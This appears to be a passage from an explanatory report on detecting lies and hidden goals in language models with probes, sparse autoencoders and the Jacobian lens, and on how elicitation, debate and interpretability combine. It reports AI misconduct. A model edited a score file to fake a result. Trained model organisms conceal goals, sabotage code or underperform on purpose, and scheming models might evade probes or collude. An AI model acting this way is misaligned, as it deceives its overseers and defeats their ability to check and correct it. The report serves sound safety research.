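For a lie detector, y is 1 if the statement is a lie and 0 if it is honest. The list w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With only two activations, h = (2, −1), weights w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability of a lie is 0.82. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) also tests a simpler version, which sets w to the average activation for lies minus the average for honest answers.

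A linear probe can fail on findability if the concept doesn't correspond to a single direction in the activations. Matching is the greater risk, because training can produce any direction that separates the examples, and with thousands of activations and only a few hundred examples, many directions do. If the chosen direction tracks something that merely accompanies lies, the probe will also fail on transfer when the two no longer occur together.

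### Sparse autoencoders

Training a probe requires labels for a concept that researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It rests on the hypothesis that a model has more features than activations, which is possible if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at a time. The autoencoder tries to recover those directions by rewriting each activation vector x as a short list of active features and then rebuilding it:

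$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The function f sets most entries of z to zero. Each column of W^dec is a candidate feature, and the matching entry of z is how active that feature is. Training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part is the error in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalizes the total activity in z, which keeps the number of active features small. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names the feature.

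Early autoencoders found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology in small models, and developers later scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. But autoencoders are trained to reconstruct a model's activations accurately from few features, and they might do that without finding the features the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data. They built activation vectors of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others, as in real models. The autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. Missing the rare ones is a problem for alignment, because they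 would include a model's representation of an unusual way to tamper with a camera.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with deliberately restricted ones. In one restricted version, every feature direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. The restricted autoencoders did almost as well on the usual tests:

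| Test | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated score for how interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How precisely single features correspond to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Whether editing features changes the output as intended | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The result undermines the tests that researchers had taken as evidence that the features were real. A convincing name for a feature is weak evidence of a match if nearly random features get names that score almost as well. But the result doesn't prove that an ordinary autoencoder's features are arbitrary, because an angle of 37 degrees still allows some learning in a space with thousands of dimensions.

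Other results support this. Korznikov and colleagues list several studies from 2025 in which autoencoder features generalized poorly to new tasks, did badly in applications, or changed with the random starting values. Moustafa and colleagues hoped that such features would isolate deception more cleanly than raw activations, since each feature is supposed to stand for one concept. In their tests on Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, probes on autoencoder features detected lies about as well as probes on raw activations.

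### Reading out words

Anthropic's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes the names from the model itself. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later in the text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

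The derivative measures how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer at the same position or a later one. Averaging it over a thousand prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt. W_U is the part of the model that converts final-layer activations into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words, often including some that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

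To check that the model uses these representations, the researchers changed them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was active partway through the model, and when the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. These experiments are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy that a pattern's label matches how the model uses it, because a probe can read information that the model never uses.

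The lens also revealed signs of misconduct. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The word "manipulation" was active while it typed the false values. In a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of responses to ordinary coding requests, while no such words were active in an unmodified model. In a test that tempts a model to commit blackmail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "fake" and "fictional" active before it wrote anything. It normally never commits blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did once the researchers suppressed those patterns.

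The lens gives a list of words rather than a statement, so the researchers have to interpret the words from context. "Manipulation" could be part of a plan or an assessment that the edit would look like manipulation. The examples show what the lens can detect, but not how often it would miss a lie or raise a false alarm.

It also covers only part of what the model represents. The words stand for a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The basic method finds only concepts that can be expressed as a single token. In one experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was processing a Spanish text. The model then named the language as French, but when asked to continue the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The list can therefore miss knowledge that a model uses only in this automatic way, even though that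 knowledge affects the output.

### How to know that a model is lying

Lie detection tests all three demands, because a lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence and differ only in what the model believes. Researchers need to know that belief in advance to tell whether a detector is right. A model trained to say the sky is green may now believe it, or may repeat it without believing anything. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a known flaw, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

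The team therefore trained 13 new models that reveal the belief in their chain of thought. One treats every user as a woman. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine "allée". When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender, but it writes in its chain of thought that it does know and should deny it.

Two probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's replies had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on models told to lie. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.) On models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The best of the three was a probe that reads the activations after the question "Did you lie?". An AI judge with access to the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed that they were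 lying.

Cooney and colleagues also corrected an influential 2025 result from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while raising false alarms on only 1% of other answers. After Cooney's team fixed how the published code set the threshold, the share of lies caught was 73.2%. Encouragingly, across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, every detector tended to catch instructed lies better when the model was more capable.

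They acknowledge a limit to their solution to the problem of belief. Anyone who can show that a model secretly believes something has already detected a lie, so researchers can test their detectors only on lies that some other method has caught. The lies that matter most for alignment may be ones that no method catches.

### Probes that detected hidden goals

A few months later, other researchers' probes succeeded on most of the same models. For the FAR.AI study *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a falsehood. Most of these falsehoods are simple enough to recognize from the conversation alone. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when asked whether it answered accurately. The researchers then tested the probes on falsehoods that a reader could recognize only by knowing what the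 model believed.

The researchers used linear probes and more flexible ones. The most flexible is a small neural network that combines activations from many tokens and six layers. After the model's answer, they often added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score when the reply was "Yes" with its score when the reply was "No". Subtracting one score from the other cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both.

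One test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often repeat the government's position. The same model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes deceptively, so the probes had to tell its truthful answers from its deceptive ones. Every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers used only answers that an AI judge had rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

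For the hidden-goal test, they asked seven of Cooney's models and one of their own about goals each model had and goals it didn't have. Each model denied having any of them, so its denials were lies only for the goals it had.

| What the model concealed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Five of the eight hidden goals | 0.904 to 0.997 |
| That it treats the user as a man | 0.83 |
| That it treats the user as a woman | 0.81 |
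| That it underperforms in mathematics | 0.63 |

The best result came from the researchers' own model, which steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs when they ask about renting computing power. The prompt states whether the user is a business customer or has a free account, and the model has this hidden goal only with business customers. When it denied the goal to them, the probe flagged 94% of the denials and 2% of honest answers. With free users, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no more than its false-alarm rate.

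Hollinsworth and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of the probe. They had trained the model to behave normally with free users, so in that role it may "believe" it has no hidden goal, in which case its denial would not be a lie. They explain the mathematics result similarly. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming, which suggests that the model had not connected the question with its own behaviour.

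Both explanations are plausible, but the rise to 0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks. With an example in the conversation, the denial contradicts something a reader can see, which makes it the kind of falsehood the probe was trained on. Explaining a missed lie by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying is also risky, because without a separate measurement of belief the same explanation would cover any miss. Even if that explanation is right, a model whose harmful aim appears only in some contexts could pass an audit in all the others, as the researchers warn.

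Several differences may explain why these probes did so much better than Cooney's. The newer probes had far more varied training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report AUROC, which measures only whether lies rank above honest answers, whereas balanced accuracy requires a threshold that works. And they kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's chain of thought, although the probes had no access to this reasoning.

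A much simpler method did as well as the probe. The researchers asked the model whether it had lied and used the difference between its probabilities of admitting and denying it as a score. The score's median AUROC on the eight hidden goals was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe. The model denied the goal every time, but an admission tended to be relatively more probable when the denial was false. Much of the information the probe used was therefore available from the output probabilities, without the activations. This might not hold for a model that training had rewarded for more confident denials.

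The probes had a clearer advantage in catching sabotage. In simulated environments, agents worked on an ordinary task and sometimes also had secret instructions to complete a hidden one. At a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than Kimi K3, a large model that monitored the transcript. Kimi K3 did not have the secret instructions, while the activations that the probes read could reflect them. But the innocent steps included those that the same agents took before starting the hidden task, so a probe could not do well only by detecting the instructions.

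### When two labels always agree

A probe trained on one kind of case may fail on another because truth and something else have identical labels in the training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing. The paper's example is a game in which a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it correctly to an ally but report the opposite to a rival.

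| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose researchers train a probe for the secret bit using only the ally's questions, where they trust the model to be honest. The secret bit and the required answer are always the same on these questions, so a probe that scores 0.9 for "1" and 0.1 for "0" could be tracking either, and more data of this kind would not show which. Testing the probe on the rival's questions would. Its AUROC there is 1 if it tracks the secret bit and 0 if it tracks the required answer, because it then ranks every case in the wrong order.

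Jayabahu trained the language model Gemma-2-9B on a game that rewarded it for lying to rivals about a secret bit, until it lied to them every time. A probe trained on both the ally's and the rival's questions could still read the bit from the final layer, scoring 1.000 on the rival's questions. A probe trained only on the ally's questions scored 0.006 on the same activations, so a probe can fail this way even when the model still represents the truth.

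The demonstration is narrow. The more successful probe had about twice as much training data, including labelled cases from rivals, so separating the two labels may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt also states the secret bit, and the probe may be reading a leftover copy of it. When the models had to infer the bit instead, none of them deceived reliably.

Another of Jayabahu's experiments shows why honest cases are not enough to validate a probe. Two probes applied to the same activations from a Llama model were both perfectly accurate on new questions from the ally, but on the rival's questions one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

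This is the same ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator, but in a probe instead of the model's answers. It doesn't always lead to the wrong result. Mallen's quirky models had it too, and probes on their middle layers mostly followed the truth. Similarly, Jayabahu found that in several models where the ally-trained probe failed at the final layer, probes trained the same way read the secret bit perfectly at earlier layers.

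### What lie detectors track instead

In most training data for lie detectors, the model lies because it was told to, the false answer is often an unlikely one, and the examples usually come in a single style. Several studies from 2026 separated these features from lying and found that many probes had been detecting them.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes could tell the characters' answers from the assistant's. But the characters' answers always followed a prompt describing the character, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. To rule this out, the researchers then placed the true and the false answer after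 the same character prompt.

A further test set truth against obedience. The model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rate "(13)", which is right but breaks the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters:

| What the probe trained on | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
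|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers in the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on the obedience test, meaning that they tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more truthful. The researchers' own probe scored 1.000. This is unsurprising, because its training data separated obedience from truth by including cases in which the model had orders to give the wrong answer. But it also did best on the tests involving flat-earthers and physicians, though its training data included neither. Training probably has to separate truth from other things besides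 obedience. On a newer Google model, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

A probe that follows the character's beliefs has failed only if the standard is what the ordinary assistant believes. Von Klinski and colleagues always use that standard, while Hollinsworth's team accept that a model's beliefs may change with its role. The stricter standard, von Klinski's, is more useful for safety because the user gets the same false answer whether or not the model believes it in character.

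How well a probe works depends heavily on the instructions in its training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes worked. With the standard instructions, which tell a model to pretend to be "an honest person" or "a deceptive person", a probe scored 0.374 on MASK benchmark questions that pressure a model to contradict facts it knows. Instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the best single probe raised the average score only from 0.689 to 0.721, while choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The researchers used the test results to make that choice, so developers could hope to match it only if they knew what kind of lie to expect.

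*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also found that probes trained on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style. Adding training examples in just four styles made the probes work on styles absent from their training data. Even then, they detected whether the model was working under a deceptive prompt, but not whether the deception had succeeded.

If probes mainly detect instructions to lie, they should miss lies that nobody asked for. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports detectors with overall AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 on two Llama models. The detectors scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed lies but only between 0.53 and 0.72 on spontaneous ones, which matter more for alignment. The overall figures hid this weakness because fewer than one in ten of the lies in the test data were spontaneous.

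### Lies about what a model knows

Liars' Bench is a collection of about 73,000 lies and honest answers from four models. In its hardest part, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, and it often denies knowing an answer that it gives correctly elsewhere. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe for Llama 3.3 has an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials. Moustafa and colleagues tried five types of probe, some more complex than a linear probe, on a Mistral model's answers, and none scored above 0.19.

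Wording is part of the problem, because nearly all the lies in this dataset are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply contains such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. To remove this clue, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. The researchers had derived directions in the activations by having the models play deceptive and honest characters. On the identical sentences, the three main directions were no better than random ones at telling lies from honest replies on Llama and Qwen.

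They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They gave each model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denials of knowledge into its replies to both sets. The difference between the average activations on the two sets separated lies from identical honest denials clearly on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. Some aliasing probably remained, because a classifier that used only the text could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. None of the six detectors that the team tested at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers caught half of the lies on any model.

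### Which demands the evidence supports

The best-supported condition is that a probe can find a difference between lies and honest answers in the model's internals. A probe trained on part of a dataset usually works on the rest, even where other probes fail. Natarajan and colleagues reached at least 0.993 this way on nine of their ten datasets, and Moustafa and colleagues reached about 0.95 on the denials of hazardous knowledge. These figures are optimistic, because such a probe can use any difference between the lies and the honest answers in that dataset, including their wording. The hidden-goal results are better evidence, because the probe had to distinguish between denials that a reader could not tell apart.

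Evidence for matching rules out only the alternatives that researchers have thought of and tested. A probe that has passed tests for obedience, style and role-play could still be tracking something else. Anthropic's experiments give stronger support, but only for the fairly simple concepts that the researchers swapped.

Transfer is the least secure. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows that probes often fail to transfer because they use the wrong directions, not because the information is missing. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.606 at detecting deliberate underperformance, and 0.832 when restricted to about 14 of the 100 directions along which the activations varied most. But choosing those directions required labelled examples of underperformance. When an AI judge instead chose directions from descriptions of what each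 seemed to represent, the score was only 0.662, although the same method raised the score for detecting lies about insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881. These results all come from one small model.

More varied data may be a more practical solution. Hollinsworth's probes kept getting better at detecting sabotage with more data, and their improvement showed no sign of levelling off at the full dataset. For now, developers can use probes to choose which answers to check more closely, but probes are not reliable enough to support a claim such as "this model has no hidden goal", which Cooney and colleagues think safety arguments would need.

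### Concepts that people lack

All the labels in these experiments stand for concepts that people already have. People can't train a labelled probe for a concept they can't recognize. A sparse autoencoder could in principle find an unfamiliar feature, but a person would have to work out what it meant, and the results on artificial data suggest that the autoencoder would miss uncommon ones. The Jacobian lens can only return words from the model's vocabulary.

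A lie detector avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't have to read the model's concept of a security flaw. Developers could ask whether the million lines of code are safe and use a probe to check whether the model believes its own answer. But the probe might have learned to detect what an informed reader would call false, because in most of Hollinsworth's training data that coincides with what the model believes is false. The hidden-goal test separates the two, and the probe mostly followed the model's belief. That is encouraging, but a hidden goal is a simple fact that training had instilled in the model. For a flaw that every expert misses, nobody could label training examples that separate the model's belief from the experts'.

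The model must also be able to express what it knows in the terms of the question. If it represents nothing that corresponds to "safe" or "in the vault", it may have no belief about the answer for a probe to detect. None of these experiments tests that case. They offer some hope that probes can recover facts people can't check, but hardly any that this will work when the model's knowledge depends on concepts people don't have.

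## Which approach adds most under which combination of conditions

Elicitation, debate and interpretability each depend on a different condition, so their value to a developer depends on which conditions hold and which tend to fail together. If each condition is either true or false, there are eight cases. The table assumes that the model isn't scheming.

| Truth salient | Honesty has an advantage | Features legible | Elicitation | Debate | Interpretability |
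|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Gives true answers cheaply | Gives true answers and better labels | Checks that the model believes its answers |
| Yes | Yes | No | Extends debate verdicts to questions nobody has time to debate | Gives true answers and better labels | Adds little |
| Yes | No | Yes | Gives true answers | Can mislead the judge | Checks that training found truth and not a reviewer's opinion |
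| Yes | No | No | Gives true answers that nobody can confirm | Can mislead the judge | Adds little |
| No | Yes | Yes | Tends to return what people believe | Gives true answers | Catches debaters that don't believe their own claims |
| No | Yes | No | Tends to return what people believe | Is the only source of true answers | Adds little |
| No | No | Yes | Tends to return what people believe | Can mislead the judge | Is the only way to find out what the model believes |
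| No | No | No | Tends to return what people believe | Can mislead the judge | Adds little |

Each approach still produces answers when the condition it depends on fails. A debate ends with a verdict even if the liar wins, and a model sounds confident even if it was trained to report popular opinion instead of the truth. A developer who trusted all three approaches equally could be worse off for using the ones that fail.

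Truth could be salient in a model whose features nobody can read, because training doesn't require anyone to know where a concept is. Training strengthens whatever computation produces the right answers, even if that computation is spread across thousands of activations that researchers can't interpret.

### Questions on which only elicitation helps

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike proposes that developers use scalable oversight wherever people, with help, can supervise a model, and rely on generalization in other cases. Those cases include tasks with very few labels, situations that differ from those in training, and tasks where evaluating an answer is no easier than producing it. For example, a twenty-year forecast is about as hard to check as to make.

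Suppose developers ask a model whether a new alloy will crack within twenty years, and its estimate combines thousands of weak regularities learned from a vast number of measurements. In a debate, each side could cite regularities in its favour, and the judge would have no way to weigh them. Interpretability researchers might find no feature that corresponds to "will crack". Elicitation could still work, because developers could train the model on alloys whose tests have finished and rely on it to judge the new one in the same way.

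But if truth isn't salient either, the model will give an equally confident forecast, and neither a debate nor a probe will reveal the difference. Elicitation therefore adds most where developers are least able to confirm that it works. They have to trust evidence from other subjects, which is the "leap of faith" that Leike dislikes. They could at least check the forecast about the alloy after twenty years.

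### How correlation changes the value of a third approach

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three conditions has an independent 50% chance of holding. The chance that debate or interpretability works is then 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Adding elicitation raises the chance that at least one approach works to 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The extra 12.5 percentage points come from the case where truth is salient but the other two conditions fail.

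Now suppose that truth is salient exactly when features are legible. Each condition still has a 50% chance, but elicitation works only when interpretability does, so adding it leaves the total at 75%. In general,

$$\text{gain from elicitation} = P(\text{debate and interpretability fail}) \times P(\text{truth salient} \mid \text{both fail})$$

If debate's success is independent of the other two, the invented numbers give:

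| Chance that truth is salient when features aren't legible | Gain from elicitation | Chance that at least one approach works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (they always coincide) | 0 points | 75% |
| 20% | 5 points | 80% |
| 50% (they are independent) | 12.5 points | 87.5% |
| 100% (exactly one of them holds) | 25 points | 100% |

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that combining safety techniques gives more protection when their failures are less correlated. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together in one case in ten billion when their failures are independent, but in one case in ten when their failures coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai compare seven techniques, including debate, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering (reading and editing a model's internal concepts), against seven general ways in which techniques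 might fail. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failures but also differ notably.

Dung and Mai infer that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. With the invented numbers, an approach that works 30% of the time, independently of debate and interpretability, adds 7.5 percentage points (0.25 × 0.3), while one that works 50% of the time, but only when interpretability also works, adds nothing.

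These sums overstate the benefit of every combination, because developers also need to know which approach has worked. If elicitation and debate both fail by returning what reviewers believe, they will agree with each other and outvote a probe that is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) illustrates the problem with human and AI judges. The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could not have gained more than 8.9 points over the AI alone. Simply combining their judgments gained 0.4 points.

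### Whether salience and legibility coincide

There is some evidence that the two conditions usually hold together. Burns and colleagues repeated their weak-to-strong experiments training only linear probes on the weak labels, leaving the models unchanged. Finetuning gave better results, but the trends were similar. The confidence loss and the chain of intermediate models both first showed promise in tests with probes. If a concept is easy to learn from weak labels with either a probe or finetuning, the same property of the representation may explain both results.

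The two conditions may also have a common cause. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has suggested that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit. If a model divides the world roughly as people do, its concept of a security flaw should be easier to train on and for researchers to recognize. Similar distractions, such as somebody's stated opinion, can also mislead both elicitation methods and probes.

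However, Farquhar's team found cases where a probe trained on correct labels recovered the truth while an unsupervised search found a character's opinion. The truth could be read from the model but was not salient enough for the unsupervised search to find. The conditions for interpretability and elicitation can therefore differ, but these cases favour interpretability. Elicitation adds something only in the opposite case, where an unsupervised search finds the truth and a trained probe does not.

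The evidence for the opposite case is thinner. In OpenAI's tests, finetuning on correct labels was more accurate than a simple probe of the final activations, so training could use knowledge that the probe missed. The Spanish experiment with Anthropic's Jacobian lens also suggests that a model uses some knowledge that the lens doesn't show. Training on a model's outputs might draw on such knowledge without anyone having to read it.

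How far the conditions coincide depends partly on what counts as legible. If legibility only requires that a probe with correct labels works, the conditions probably coincide most of the time, and elicitation adds little. If people must also be confident that they have matched a feature to the right concept, and that the match will hold on new data, legibility fails much more often. Training doesn't have to meet those demands, although developers who want assurance that it worked will face similar ones. Researchers could test this directly by training models on weak labels in many subjects, applying probes from other subjects to the same questions, and counting how often the training gives correct answers when the probes don't.

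### What OpenAI's plan assumed

Burns and colleagues intended elicitation as one step in a larger plan. Developers would first align a model just capable enough to automate alignment research, check it with interpretability and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior), and then have it work out how to align much smarter models. Correlated failures are especially harmful in this plan, because if features can't be interpreted whenever truth isn't salient, interpretability will fail as a check exactly when elicitation has gone wrong.

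The researchers list six assumptions behind the plan. Comparing them with what the other approaches need shows how much the three have in common:

| Assumption | Why elicitation needs it | Do debate and interpretability need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The base model isn't scheming | A scheming model could lie wherever nobody can check | Less so, because debate gives an opponent a reason to expose lies and interpretability doesn't rely on answers |
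| Elicited concepts withstand optimization, or don't have to | A model trained against a flawed reward learns to exploit the flaws | Yes, because debaters can exploit judges and models can learn to evade probes |
| The concept developers want is natural to the model | Otherwise training finds a different concept | Interpretability does, and debate does when an answer needs explaining in human terms |
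| Takeoff is gradual | Somewhat superhuman models must exist for long enough to finish the work | Yes |
| Moderately superhuman models can solve alignment | A much larger gap would go beyond what the experiments cover | Debate does, because a wider gap can weaken the judge |
| Nobody has to settle hard questions about human values first | Developers couldn't otherwise say what to elicit | Yes |

The assumption about optimization matters most for how developers could use an elicited concept. Suppose a reward model passes 1% of unsafe programs. That may be good enough if people use it to check one program at a time. But if a coding model tries 1,000 unsafe variants during training, about ten will pass, and training will reinforce those.

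Burns and colleagues distinguish between a concept robust enough to serve as a reward model and one that people could only consult by hand, as an "oracle". Truth could be salient enough to use as an oracle but not as a reward model. When Leike wrote about combining the approaches, his team had not yet studied how well a reward model trained on weak labels holds up under optimization.

### A budget of four orders of magnitude

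Leike also estimates how large a gap the combined approaches might bridge, measured in effective pretraining compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. The target is a model up to about four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) beyond human level. He puts superintelligence at more than ten orders of magnitude beyond human level and would leave that problem to automated researchers.

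His rough budget has three parts:

- Plain weak-to-strong training might contribute one order of magnitude.
- Evaluation being easier than generation should contribute at least one or two. In OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, the gap between what workers could write and what they could evaluate corresponded to two or three.
- Scalable oversight or other techniques would have to cover the remaining one or two.

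For example, factors of 10, 100 and 10 multiply to 10,000, which is the target of four orders of magnitude. Leike calls that target a rough educated guess and pretraining compute an imperfect measure of ability. Models also have uneven skills. GPT-4 could beat anyone at trivia but lost to most educated people at arithmetic. A model that outperforms alignment researchers at everything relevant may therefore be far better than them at many other tasks, which would make the gap wider than four orders of magnitude.

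The budget looks much worse for questions where only elicitation helps. Evaluating an answer to such a question is no easier than producing it, so the second contribution disappears, and debate can't supply the third. That leaves only plain weak-to-strong training, so the budget covers a factor of 10 instead of 10,000. Better elicitation methods might cover more, but they would have to make up the whole difference alone.

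### With and without scheming

The eight cases in the table assume that the model isn't trying to mislead anyone. In his LessWrong post on weak supervision, Ansh Radhakrishnan proposes judging every method twice, once under that assumption and once assuming the model is scheming in the way that would most damage the method.

One proposal for comparing the approaches when models aren't scheming is to run "sandwiching" experiments. Researchers choose a subject where they know the right answers, hide those answers from the method under test, and let it use any technique that improves the results. A weak model can stand in for the human, and it is the only model that may be trained on some of the correct labels. Researchers can then compare elicitation, debate and combinations of the two on the same task.

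To test a method against scheming, a red team produces copies of the strong model that try to undermine the method, and a blue team must still get good results from those copies. Radhakrishnan thinks this is probably too harsh on elicitation. Some elicitation methods analyze a model's internals, so the red team would have to be allowed to shape those internals, which a real scheming model may be unable to do. The test also doesn't measure progress in understanding which concepts models tend to learn in training, a goal of much weak-to-strong research.

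A commenter on the post expects that no weak-to-strong technique can pass such a test, but that some forms of scalable oversight can. This seems right about how the approaches differ, because debate gives an opponent a reason to expose a false answer, while elicitation relies on the model's tendency to generalize honestly, which a scheming model lacks. Debate still requires an opponent that tries to win instead of colluding with the model, even if both are scheming.

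Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model is scheming, in which case all three approaches fail, and that their conditions are otherwise independent. With the earlier numbers, debate and interpretability together have a 0.8 × 75% = 60% chance of success, and adding elicitation raises it to 0.8 × 87.5% = 70%. If debate instead worked against half of scheming models, the total would be 80%, a further gain of 10 points, which is as much as elicitation adds.

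### Training on hard subjects that people can check

Radhakrishnan also questions whether developers need models to generalize from easy questions to hard ones so soon. The subjects people can check aren't always easier. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as alignment research, and people may be better at judging it only because they have worked on it longer. Developers could train a model on cryptography with reliable labels, then rely on it to apply the same standards to alignment research. Radhakrishnan calls this domain generalization, as opposed to difficulty generalization, and expects it to be easier, though he thinks people will eventually need both.

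Cryptography also helps because when somebody breaks a cipher that experts had approved, this produces a label that contradicts the experts' earlier opinion. A model that had learned to predict what a reviewer would pass would get that example wrong, so training would favour a model that reports the truth over that kind of human simulator. Few subjects provide such corrections regularly, and the corrections don't remove the problem entirely, because a model could still imitate the best-informed people of a later date.

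The evidence on transfer between subjects is mixed. A probe that Canavan's team trained on simple "larger than" statements had some success in recognizing malicious computer commands, but in the planning experiments, changing a problem's form hurt more than making it longer. Cryptography and alignment research probably differ in both form and content. A scheming model could also tell the two apart and behave well only in the one where people can check its answers.

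### Where the approaches fall on a ten-level scale

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Martin (2023) ranks possible worlds by which technique would be enough to align transformative AI. Each technique builds on those below it.

| Level | What is enough | Connection to the three approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special technique | None needed |
| 2 | RLHF | One reason it might be enough is that models naturally lean towards honesty |
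| 3 | Constitutional AI, which adds feedback from AI models | None specific |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | Includes ideas from the report on eliciting latent knowledge |
| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | Includes debate |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Detects and penalizes signs of deceptive thinking |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but contained systems | Uses oversight and interpretability to study failures |
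| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Earlier techniques fail suddenly as models become more capable |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | None applies |
| 10 | Nothing | None applies |

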